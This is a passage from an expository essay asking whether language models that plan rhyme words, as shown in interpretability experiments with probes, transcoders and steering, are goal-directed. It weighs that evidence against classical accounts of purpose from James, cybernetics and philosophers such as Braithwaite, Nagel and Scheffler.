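# Means-end flexibility as a test of goal-directedness in language models that plan rhymes

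## How a language model writes a rhyming line, and what is in dispute

Means-end flexibility is the capacity to reach an end by different means when circumstances change. A commuter who takes the ferry because the bridge is closed shows this capacity. Several accounts of goal-directed behaviour in cybernetics and philosophy treat it as the mark of a system that pursues a goal. Since 2025, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, have provided a new test case for those accounts by writing rhymed couplets. Researchers found that some models represent the word that will end a line (the target word) before they write the line. When the researchers replaced that word inside the model, the model often wrote a different line that ended in the new word. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described the first such experiment in plain language in *Tracing the thoughts of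 a large language model* (2025), which credits the model with "adaptive flexibility". Whether that description is right depends on how the model produced the new line.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, and special characters such as the newline that ends a line. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then takes in the lengthened sequence and computes the next set of probabilities. Verse comes out the same way as prose, token by token, and the model cannot go back to revise. Take an invented couplet:

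> The sailor hung his lantern on the wall,
> And listened for the distant seagull's call.

When the model has written "And listened for the", the word "call" appears nowhere in the text. If the word has already been selected, that selection is represented inside the model.

A language model contains a stack of layers, 16 in the small model Llama 3.2 1B and 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. At every token position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is the internal activity at that position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of component. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process information within a position, and attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse. The activity at a given token can therefore influence everything the model writes afterwards but cannot be changed by it.

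The newline after the first line is a natural place to look for a plan, because it is the first position at which the model has the complete first line and the last before it produces the first word of the second. A plan that shapes the second line from its first word must exist by then. Lindsey and colleagues found representations of candidate rhyme words at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The sound could instead come from the word "wall" itself, just before the newline. Attention could retrieve it from there whenever it is needed, including at the very end of the second line. A model that worked this way could write the line without regard to its last word and choose a rhyme only on reaching the end. The Anthropic researchers had expected to find this kind of improvisation.

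### Features, and the tools that find them

A model's internal activity consists of unlabelled numbers, and single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the model representing more concepts than it has neurons, which forces it to spread each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activity that stands for one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or the sound "-all".

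One tool for finding features is the transcoder, a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP using far more units, of which only a few are active at once. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it in two steps:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity entering the MLP, $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The function $f$ turns weak or negative values into zeros. Training favours a close estimate and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all of $\mathbf{z}$ is zero on any given token. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features for each layer. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the passages of text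 that activate it most strongly and at the words it makes more likely. Lindsey and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features take the activity at one layer as input and contribute to the estimated output of all later layers.

A transcoder is an approximate substitute for parts of the original model, so it can misrepresent how that model works. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of a varied set of prompts. Even a transcoder that closely matches a model's outputs can be wrong about the intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a toy network with known inner workings, in which a cross-layer transcoder can replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's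 behaviour. A claim that a model plans could be wrong in this way, because it is a claim about intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the diagrams they draw from transcoders as hypotheses to be checked by experiments on the original model.

A probe is a simpler tool. Researchers store the model's activity at some position over many texts, then train a small classifier to predict something from it, such as the word the model will write eight tokens later. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activity contains enough information to predict that word.

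Transcoders and probes are used to read a model's activity, while steering changes that activity as the model writes. To steer with a transcoder, the researcher edits the list of feature strengths from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z}'$, computes the difference $\Delta = W_{dec}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$, and adds it to the MLP's output. The rest of the model then runs as usual. Suppression lowers a feature's strength to zero or below. Injection adds a feature that the text did not activate, such as one for "green" taken from a different poem.

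Steering does not require a transcoder. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activity over lines that end in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to the activity at a single token. Activation patching, an even cruder method, overwrites the activity at one position with activity copied from a different prompt.

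### Why a read-out is not enough

A probe that correctly predicts "call" from the model's activity at the newline does not by itself show that the model has planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Because the output is regular, a probe could learn to predict "12" from the model's activity at "4", four tokens earlier. Yet the model needs only a rule for adding two to the last number. It doesn't have to represent 12 in advance or use it to choose the numbers in between.

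Something close to this happens in real models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets completed by models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe at the first token after it. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the rhyme information at the newline is real and specific to the task.

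Ma and Rui then patched the newline, replacing its activity at every layer with activity from a prompt that set a different rhyme. They counted how often the second line matched the new rhyme. For each model, they sampled 100 lines, 20 from each of five pairs of prompts.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the newline | New rhyme after patching the first line's last word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
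| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

The information at the newline had a sizeable effect on the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other two models, the probe detected information that the model hardly used, at least for choosing the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest this could happen because the newline attends strongly to the word before it and picks up the rhyme incidentally, but no later computation uses it from there.

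The last column is hard to interpret because a new rhyme after overwriting the early-layer activity at "wall" is compatible with both planning and improvisation. That activity represents little more than the word itself, so overwriting it is close to changing the word in the first line of the poem. This is an inference from the design, not a claim that Ma and Rui make.

A smaller model shows the same gap between holding information and using it. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where the rhyme changed. The activity at the following newline differed measurably within a pair, so it carried information about that word. Copying this activity from one poem into the other, at all layers, produced the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying, a difference well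 within chance.

Steering is evidence of a plan only if an injection made well before the rhyme is due changes the rhyme. In most of Jacopin's tests, injecting a feature for a new rhyme word had an effect only at the last token before the rhyme. A model that improvised its rhymes would respond there too, because the injection directly makes it output the word. When Jacopin injected "around" at the newline and let the same model compose the whole line, "around" became the first word of that line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end did not change to the new sound.

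This kind of test is still needed even with better ways to read a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models to turn internal activity into English sentences and back. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline of a couplet, and it produced sentences that named a rhyme word still to come. Because the method also produces plainly false sentences about the text, the team checked the rhyme word by steering, which worked about half the time.

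### Forward planning, backward planning and licensing

Hanna and Ameisen split planning into two causal conditions. Forward planning requires that the model represent a later word early, and that this representation cause the model to produce that word. In the sailor couplet, the representation would be a feature for "call" that is active at the newline and without which the line would end differently. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one.

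A line prepares for a target word by licensing it, which means that the earlier words make the target a likely and fitting continuation. "And listened for the distant seagull's" licenses "call" but not "shawl", though both rhyme with "wall". A line that prepared for "shawl" might be "And wrapped his shoulders in a woollen shawl". Licensing comes in degrees, and Hanna and Ameisen concede that it is harder to measure than a rhyme, because most half-finished lines leave room for many endings.

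A model could meet one condition without the other. It might represent "shawl" at the newline, still write "And listened for the distant seagull's", and finish with "shawl". That would be forward planning alone, and the line would be nonsense. Hanna and Ameisen's example "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a less obvious case. A representation of "Austin" may be active at "Texas" and may cause "Austin" to appear two tokens later. This is also forward planning alone, because the model would have written "is" without that representation.

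Their smallest example of backward planning is the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write the article before "accountant", but the correct article depends on that noun. In the Qwen-3 models, setting the features for the coming noun to zero made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. The effect on "a", the more common article, was close to zero, which suggests that the models write "a" by default and need the noun only to write "an".

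Maar and colleagues use the same two terms more loosely. They define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later word, and they add the causal requirements only when they define *successful* planning. Under the looser definition, a good probe result could count as forward planning, and the even-number model shows why that is too weak a standard. The causal sense is the relevant one for a question about goals.

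### The dispute

Even the causal sense leaves something open, as the even-number model can also show. Suppose someone steers the model by overwriting the "4" in its activity with a "10". The model goes on to print 12, 14, 16. (This is an inference from Hanna and Ameisen's example; they do not take it this far.) The number it reaches ten tokens later has changed, and all the numbers on the way have changed to suit, but the change ran forward from the overwritten number, and nothing in the model ever stood for the final one.

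The dispute is over whether a rewritten line of verse is evidence that the model is pursuing a goal. The new line looks like a new means to a new end, which accounts of goal-directedness require. But a system that only completes patterns, producing each word from learned links with whatever is already active in it, might also write a new line when someone changes one of its inputs.

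## The criterion of a fixed end reached by varying means

William James gave a much-quoted early statement of this requirement in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he sought to distinguish intelligent from mechanical behaviour. Iron filings fly straight towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and stay there, although a short detour round the edge would bring them into contact. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped in an upturned jar of water, and a frog in the same position, which swims about until it finds the rim. Romeo and the frog have a fixed end and can vary their path indefinitely, whereas the filings have a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet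 depends on accident.

James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them are the mark of a mind. He took varying means as evidence that an idea of the unrealised end, together with the circumstances, determines what the agent does. He did not consider a useful result enough, since digestion is useful and most people attribute it to automatic mechanism. The physiologists he discussed therefore looked for a result that stayed the same when they altered the machinery. A headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, two nineteenth-century writers on the nervous system, argued that a mere trigger mechanism would have moved only the stump, just as the right trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James was interested in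 their test, but left open whether they were right about the frog.

### Purpose as control by error

Half a century later, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave an account of purpose that made no reference to the mind. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* classified the behaviour of animals and machines by input and output alone. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Its ideas grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work, which *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes as an unsuccessful attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

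In this classification, behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event, such as a torpedo's contact with a ship.

| Kind of behaviour | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object does not supply the energy | A soaring bird |
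| Active, without purpose | No final condition towards which the movement tends | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | No signal from the goal alters the movement once it has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | The object follows the goal's present position | An amoeba following a source |
| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | The object heads for the goal's future position | A cat chasing a mouse |

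Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they used machines to clarify it. A gun serves a purpose for whoever fires it, but reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works, since one can fire it at random. Torpedoes with target-seeking mechanisms, which they called intrinsically purposeful, differ from the gun in using negative feedback. The torpedo's behaviour at each moment depends on the margin of error between its position and the target's, and signals from the target restrict any movement that would carry it too far. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological", the traditional term for whatever happens for the sake of an end, for purposeful behaviour controlled by such feedback. The error that causes each movement already exists when the movement begins, so this definition does not require a future event to act on the present.

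The paper suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, yet it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog. These claims are consistent only because the paper requires signals from the goal "at some time", and the snake receives its signals before it strikes. The snake can hit frogs in different places by making different movements, but it strikes too fast to correct a movement once it has begun.

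### A thermostat under two disturbances

The definitions that philosophers and biologists went on to give are easier to follow with a single example. Take a room with an electric heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C. Once the room has settled, its temperature is

$$T = T_{out} + \frac{u}{k}$$

where $T_{out}$ is the temperature outside, $u$ is the heater's power in watts, and $k$ is the heat the room loses, in watts, for each degree by which it is warmer than the outside. With the window shut, $k$ is 100, and with the window ajar it is 150. (The numbers are invented and the physics is simplified.) On a 10 °C day with the window shut, 1,000 W keeps the room at 20 °C.

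The thermostat measures the room temperature at intervals, long enough apart for the room to settle, and adjusts the power by a fixed rule:

$$u_{new} = u + g\,(r - T)$$

Here $r$ is the setting, $r - T$ is the error, and $g$ is the number of watts the thermostat adds for each degree of error. Suppose $g$ is 50 and the outside temperature drops to 5 °C, so the room falls to 15 °C. The error is 5 degrees, so the thermostat adds 250 W and the room warms to 17.5 °C. The next readings are 18.75 and 19.4 °C, and the power approaches 1,500 W. Then someone leaves the window ajar. The room falls to 15 °C again, and this time the power climbs towards 2,250 W as the room returns to 20 °C.

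Feedback can also make errors grow if it corrects too strongly. Suppose the thermostat adds 250 W per degree instead of 50. With the window shut, after the first drop to 15 °C, the heater's correction takes the room up to 27.5 °C and the next takes it down to 8.75 °C. The swings widen until the heater reaches its limits. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same fault in a machine that follows a moving light, and they compared it with a symptom of damage to the cerebellum. When a patient with this damage lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely and spills the water.

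The thermostat compensates for the weather and the window without detecting either. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, makes the same point about a car's cruise control, which cannot detect hills, headwinds or a trailer. It compares the actual speed, say 70 miles per hour, with the speed the driver has set, say 65, and acts on the difference of minus 5. In Cziko's terms, such a system controls what it senses, not what it does. One can therefore predict how long a journey will take at a controlled speed, but not how much fuel it will use, because fuel use varies with the disturbances. The steady speed reading corresponds to James's fixed end, and the fluctuating output to his varying means.

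### Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), defined goal-directedness by the range of conditions under which a system succeeds. Let $e$ be the system's initial state and $f$ a complete set of relevant conditions in its surroundings. Together they determine a chain of causes and effects, $c(e,f)$. Let $\gamma$ be the class of chains that end in the goal. In slightly modernised notation, two sets then describe the system:

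$$\varphi = \{\, f : c(e,f) \in \gamma \,\}, \qquad C = \{\, c(e,f) : f \in \varphi \,\}$$

The set $\varphi$, which Braithwaite called the variancy, contains the circumstances in which the system reaches the goal, and $C$ contains the causal chains by which it does so. Plasticity is the ability to reach one goal in varied circumstances, often by different chains. If the heater's maximum is 3,000 W, its variancy is every combination of outdoor temperature and window position for which the required power, $k(20 - T_{out})$, is between 0 and 3,000 W. With the window shut, the room can reach 20 °C when it is as cold as −10 °C outside. With the window ajar, the limit is 0 °C.

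Circumstances can vary without the means varying. A heater may need 1,500 W both on a cold day with the window shut and on a mild day with it ajar. A heater stuck at 1,000 W is a clearer example. On a 10 °C day, it brings the room to 20 °C from either 12 °C or 25 °C without changing what it does. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) summarises plasticity as reaching an outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. Because of the "or", this heater qualifies on its different starting positions alone, so a criterion of varying means must require both.

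Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), concentrated on the match between a response and the situation it meets. His definition of directive correlation involves an earlier state of affairs $V$, a later condition of the environment $E$, a response $R$ at the same time as $E$, and an outcome $G$ later still. Let $F(R,E) = 0$ hold for exactly those pairs of response and environment that produce $G$. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to $G$, if $V$ affects both of them and if, over some range of values $v$ of $V$,

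$$F\big(R(v),E(v)\big) = 0 \ \text{ for every } v, \qquad F\big(R(v),E(v')\big) \neq 0 \ \text{ whenever } E(v) \neq E(v')$$

Each response would have produced $G$ in its own situation and failed in one that called for a different response. In the heated room, $V$ is the weather and the position of the window when the thermostat starts to respond. $E$ is the heat the room loses at 20 °C, $R$ is the power the heater settles at, and $F(R,E)$ is $R - E$. In the three matching pairs, $R$ and $E$ are both 1,000 W, both 1,500 W, or both 2,250 W. If the heater settled at 1,000 W when the loss was 1,500 W, the room would stay too cold. The stuck heater fails this definition even on a day when it happens to produce 20 °C, because its response would have been the same in any weather.

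Sommerhoff later applied the same idea to animals. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, von Glasersfeld (1990) repeats Sommerhoff's example of a rat that has learned its way through a maze to a food box. If the experimenter floods the maze, the rat swims to the box, even though hardly any of the movements it learned help it get there. Sommerhoff concluded that a psychologist who lists an animal's responses is really listing its goals.

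The American philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the most detailed version, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and in lectures of 1977. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, reports its main parts. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external changes that threaten to prevent the goal. Describe the room by three variables: $a$ for the outside temperature, $b$ for the heat loss per degree and $c$ for the heater's power. Persistence then has the form

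$$T(a,b,c) = 20, \qquad T(a',b,c) \neq 20, \qquad T(a',b,c') = 20$$

where $a'$ is the disturbance and $c'$ the compensating change. With the numbers above, $T(10,100,1000)$ is 20, $T(5,100,1000)$ is 15, and $T(5,100,1500)$ is 20 again. The middle term matters, because it shows that the system would have missed its goal if it had carried on as before. Tugby builds this into the word "disturbance", which covers only events that would prevent the outcome if the system did nothing about them.

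Requiring persistence excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if a program controls it. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Suppes (2012) recounts Nagel's objection that a program in Mayr's sense controls the knee-jerk reflex, but the reflex isn't persistent, so control by a program is not sufficient for goal-directedness.

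Nagel's remaining condition is that the variables must be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The condition allows a thermostat to make the heater's power depend on the heat loss, as long as that dependence comes from the way the system is put together. Nagel's illustration, which Bedau quotes, is the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If the governor is disconnected, the laws of nature allow any engine speed to occur with any spread of the arms. Likewise, if the thermostat is unplugged, a 5 °C day is compatible with a heater power of 0 W or 3,000 W. Nagel added the condition to exclude things like a marble in a bowl, which returns to the same place from many starting points. Bedau argues that no version of the condition succeeds.

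All these definitions must also allow for failure. The thermostat that adds 250 W per degree may never settle at 20 °C, and a homing torpedo may miss every ship, yet neither is simply aimless. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. Nothing the cat does shows that it is after a mouse rather than a bird. The obvious remedy is to include what the system would have done in other circumstances, such as pouncing if a mouse had appeared. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, accordingly defines having a goal as having a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it. On any such account, one run of a system is weak evidence of a goal, so an experimenter has to change something and run it again.

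### Three conditions that can come apart

The conclusion an experiment supports depends on what the experimenter changes. Let $m(g,s)$ be what a system does when its end is $g$ and its circumstances are $s$. There are three possible findings.

- **End-dependence:** a change of the end brings a matching change of the means. The circumstances stay as they are, $m(g,s)$ differs from $m(g',s)$, and each reaches its own end.
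- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the same end from different circumstances by different routes. The end stays as it is, $m(g,s)$ differs from $m(g,s')$, and both reach $g$.
- **Persistence:** a system disturbed on its way to an end alters its behaviour so as still to reach it. Both the end and the starting circumstances stay as they are, and the change comes in the middle of a run.

Braithwaite's notation doesn't distinguish plasticity from persistence. His $f$ covers all the relevant conditions, including later ones, so a case where someone opens a window halfway through counts as one more member of $\varphi$. Kodaj distinguishes the two using the example of a rat in a maze with food at its centre. The rat's behaviour is plastic if it finds the food from whichever entrance the experimenter chooses, and persistent if it finds another way when the experimenter blocks a passage it was about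 to take.

Three simpler heaters show that each condition can hold alone. Suppose it is 10 °C outside and the window is shut, unless the table states otherwise. The first heater has a dial but no sensors, and it always supplies 100 W for every degree the dial is set above 10. The second has no dial. When someone switches it on, it measures the outside temperature once and sets its power from a printed card: 500 W for 15 °C, 1,000 W for 10 °C, 1,500 W for 5 °C. The third has a room thermostat sealed at 20 °C, which corrects the power continuously, but a faulty lock lets the heater start only when it is 10 °C outside.

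| Heater | Someone wants 22 °C | Start on a 5 °C day | Window left ajar halfway through | Condition it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial, no sensors | 22 °C | 15 °C | 16.7 °C | End-dependence |
| Printed card | 20 °C | 20 °C | 16.7 °C | Plasticity |
| Sealed thermometer, faulty lock | 20 °C | 5 °C (stays off) | 20 °C | Persistence |
| Ordinary thermostat | 22 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | All three |

The heater with the printed card uses the right means for each kind of weather the card covers, but no part of it stands for 20 °C. Someone who wanted 22 °C would have to rewrite every line, because each line affects the result in only one kind of weather. An ordinary thermostat uses a single setting in every correction, so turning the dial changes what the heater will do in all weather. Cruise control works the same way, with buttons that raise or lower the set speed.

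The classical definitions all hold the end fixed. Braithwaite's variancy belongs to one goal, Sommerhoff's correlation holds with respect to one outcome, and Nagel's adjustments restore one state. James put it most directly: when the circumstances change, an intelligent agent acts differently but still arrives at the same end. Even the experimenter who amputated the frog's foot took away a means and left the end alone. Replacing the target word inside a language model does the opposite. The first line of the couplet stays the same, the end changes, and the researcher looks for a matching change in the words that lead up to it. That is a test of end-dependence, the one condition of the three that the classical authors did not make part of their criterion. (The comparison is an inference from the definitions and the design of the experiments.)

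End-dependence is some evidence of goal-directedness, because a system that used its end to select its means ought to show it. But a gun also shows it, since aiming at a different target sends the bullet along a different path to a different place, and Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the gun as an example of a machine without a purpose of its own. A sharper difficulty comes from James, who wrote that altering the conditions that act on inorganic matter produces a different apparent end each time. When someone alters a model's internal activity and the line comes out with a new ending, James's description fits as well as the description of a new end pursued by new means. The right description depends on whether the altered activity served as the end being pursued, like the setting on a thermostat, or as one more condition acting on the line, like the overwritten "4" in the model that prints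 even numbers.

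## Cases where means vary but no goal is pursued

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. It rolls right from the left rim and left from the right rim, which is plasticity. If someone flicks it on the way, it still comes to rest at the bottom, which is persistence. It also shows end-dependence of a sort, because tilting the bowl moves the lowest point and the ball takes a new path there. (This last step is an inference.) The ball meets these three conditions as well as an ordinary thermostat does, yet hardly anyone thinks it is pursuing a goal.

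The equations are alike too. Near the bottom of a smooth round bowl, the force on the ball is

$$F = -\kappa\,(x - x_0)$$

where $x$ is the ball's position, $x_0$ is the lowest point, and $\kappa$ depends on the ball's weight and the curve of the bowl. The thermostat changes its power by $g(r - T)$. Both act against the distance from a resting value and in proportion to it. But $r$ is the position of a dial, a separate part with which the thermostat compares the temperature, while $x_0$ is only a name for the place where the slope happens to be zero. The slope under the ball moves it, and nothing in the bowl registers how far it has to go. A dent halfway up the side makes this visible: a ball that rolls into the dent stays there, like James's iron filings behind their card, although a small climb over the lip would let it carry on down.

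A pendulum is another such case. It comes to rest at the bottom of its arc after any gust of wind, and if someone moves the pivot, it comes to rest below the pivot's new position.

### Attempts to exclude the ball

Nagel replied by requiring that the variables be independent. Tugby explains in *Teleology* how this requirement is meant to apply to the ball: the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that restores it, so the two are not independent. Bedau tried six readings of the requirement and found a counterexample to each.

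If the condition requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, since air temperature changes the pendulum's length. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet meets it. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, because they respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the correction excludes every goal-directed system that works properly, since such a system succeeds by matching its correction to the disturbance.

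Nagel's later version allowed for this by accepting a dependence that comes from the system's own construction, as in a steam engine with a governor. Bedau replied that if the bowl is broken, the ball's displacement no longer produces a restoring force, so the dependence comes from the system's construction here too. This is his most damaging example, because it applies Nagel's own test for the governor to the ball. The last reading requires the causal connection to be indirect, and Bedau met this requirement with a pendulum whose rubber band warms and cools with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

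Other defenders require negative feedback, which the ball lacks because it has no sensor. Still others accept that the ball is goal-directed. Braithwaite and Nagel both thought that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and Tugby asks why the ball can't have a very small degree of it, since it recovers only from disturbances that leave it inside the bowl. Nagel himself resisted this conclusion. If nearly every process that settles down has a goal, calling something goal-directed tells us little about it.

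Bedau thinks the ball has no goal because its coming to rest does nobody any good. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. That marble's movements do serve an end, but it rolls exactly as it would in a kitchen bowl. So even if Bedau is right about what goals are, his condition cannot help an experimenter find out whether an end is steering a system's behaviour.

### The moth and the wasp

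A moth has sensors, and it does well on all three conditions. It reaches a lamp from any side of the garden, returns after a gust blows it away, and follows the lamp when someone moves it. Biologists have long explained this as a tropism, an automatic turning in response to a stimulus. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that researchers who study animal minds use insects flying to light as their standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, though Nagel and Mayr would have counted the same flight as goal-directed.

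The moth may not be heading for the lamp. In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) report high-speed footage showing that insects turn their backs towards a lamp. Under an open sky, the brightest region is overhead, so this reflex keeps an insect upright. Beside a lamp, it keeps bending the flight path, so the insect circles. Someone who moved the lamp and saw the moths follow would have good evidence for all three conditions but would still name the wrong goal.

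The digger wasp *Sphex* fails differently, by repeating a step she has already completed. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while she was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in alone to inspect again. He did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket in without inspecting first.

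The wasp shows plasticity, since she brings prey home from wherever she catches it. She also shows persistence as far as the entrance, because she retrieves a cricket that has moved. But each time the cricket is moved, she fails to get it into the burrow. Fabre's experiment did not test end-dependence, because he never gave her a different end. Her inspection seems unconnected to its purpose. She inspects because a cricket has just arrived at the entrance, whether or not she has already checked the burrow.

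The story works better as an illustration than as evidence about wasps. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, points out that Fabre also found wasps that dragged the cricket straight into the burrow after two or three displacements, a result most retellings leave out.

Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives a general reason not to attribute goals in cases like these. His "unity condition" allows an explanation by goals only if it brings together a class of behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. A thermostat set to 68 °F closes its switch at 66 °F and opens it at 70 °F, and this rule explains everything it does without mentioning a goal of 68 °F. Similarly, a chameleon's tongue strikes at flies would not count as goal-directed if one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained them all. But when an animal gets food by digging, climbing,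 leaping or keeping still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds, the only thing these episodes have in common is that the animal had evidence that what it did would bring food.

The condition comes in degrees, and it is stricter than the cybernetic accounts, which treated the thermostat as a model case. It also gives a reason to doubt that flexible behaviour is goal-directed until someone has looked for a simple rule behind it. The hunting spider *Portia* makes long detours round obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way, and appears to survey the route before it sets out. Okasha describes experiments in which the spider chose its direction at each moment by whether it could see horizontal lines.

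### Scheffler's three problems

The examples of the ball and the moth suggest that behavioural definitions of goal-directedness are too broad. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), Israel Scheffler argued that such definitions also fail for creatures that plainly have goals.

One problem is that the goal object may be absent, as when a cat waits at an empty mousehole or a salmon swims home to a stream that has dried up. This problem is most serious for definitions of goal-directedness based on feedback, because they require signals from the target.

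In another case, the animal never reaches its goal even though nothing is absent. Scheffler's example is a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, consider the possibility of failure part of what "trying" means, since a lion that always caught its gazelle would not need to try.

The usual repair, as with the cat, is to ask what the dog would have done if the door had opened. Tugby reports an objection from the philosopher Lowell Nissen. Suppose the door opens on a hard frost, and the dog feels the cold and stays in. The test then implies that it never wanted to leave. Adding "provided its goal had not changed" would make the definition circular, because it uses the notion the definition was supposed to explain. Restricting the test to ideal conditions is also circular, though less obviously, because one must know the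 goal to know which conditions are ideal for it. Even with better wording, we would still have to explain what makes it true that the dog would leave, and the natural answer is that it wants to get out.

This is a serious objection to a definition, but less serious for an experimenter, who needs evidence of a goal and not an analysis of the word. A dog that leaves through whichever door someone opens probably wanted to get out, even though a frost could have produced a misleading result. (The distinction is an inference from Tugby's discussion, which is about definitions.)

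Experimenters face the problem of multiple goals. A cat that waits at a mousehole sometimes gets a mouse and sometimes gets a bowl of cream from its owner. Its waiting is plastic with respect to both results, but it is waiting for the mouse. More generally, any behaviour that reliably produces one result also produces whatever goes along with that result. For example, a rewritten line of verse ends on a particular word, completes a rhyme and forms a plausible sentence at once.

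Sometimes an experiment can separate results that normally occur together. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over a day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant and may also help them survive. The philosopher Larry Wright thought it did so by giving them a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely protects them from predators. Experimenters can use a lamp to change the light without changing the oxygen supply or the risk from predators, and such experiments show that the plankton respond to light.

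Some cyberneticists answered all three of Scheffler's problems by appealing to an internal representation of the goal. On the view that the philosopher Garson attributes to Manier and Adams, a feedback system is goal-directed because such a representation governs it, whether or not the system reaches the goal. The cat can represent a mouse that isn't there, and it represents a mouse rather than cream. Garson notes that it is difficult to say what makes an inner state a representation without relying on the idea of a function.

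On this view, a language model that represents a target word in advance is goal-directed only if that representation governs its behaviour. Such models look like good candidates, but a word can be active inside a system and affect what it does without the system choosing anything because it leads to that word.

### Behaviour that occurs because of where it leads

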